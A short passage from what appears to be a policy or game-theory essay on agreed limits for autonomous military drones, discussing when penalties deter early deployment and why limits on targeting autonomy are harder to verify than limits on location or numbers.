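Agreed limits matter most when *x* is below 1, since each state then gains by fielding early whatever the other does. A penalty for breaking the agreement could change that if it exceeded 1 − *x*. At *x* = 0.8, for example, losing a trade deal or an ally's support could be enough if the loss were worth more than 0.2. But other states can impose the penalty only if they detect the breach. As with the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, examining a drone may not show whether it waits for an operator's approval, and a software update can change whether it does overnight. Limits on where drones may fly, or how many a state may station near a border, are easier to check than limits on how the drones choose targets.
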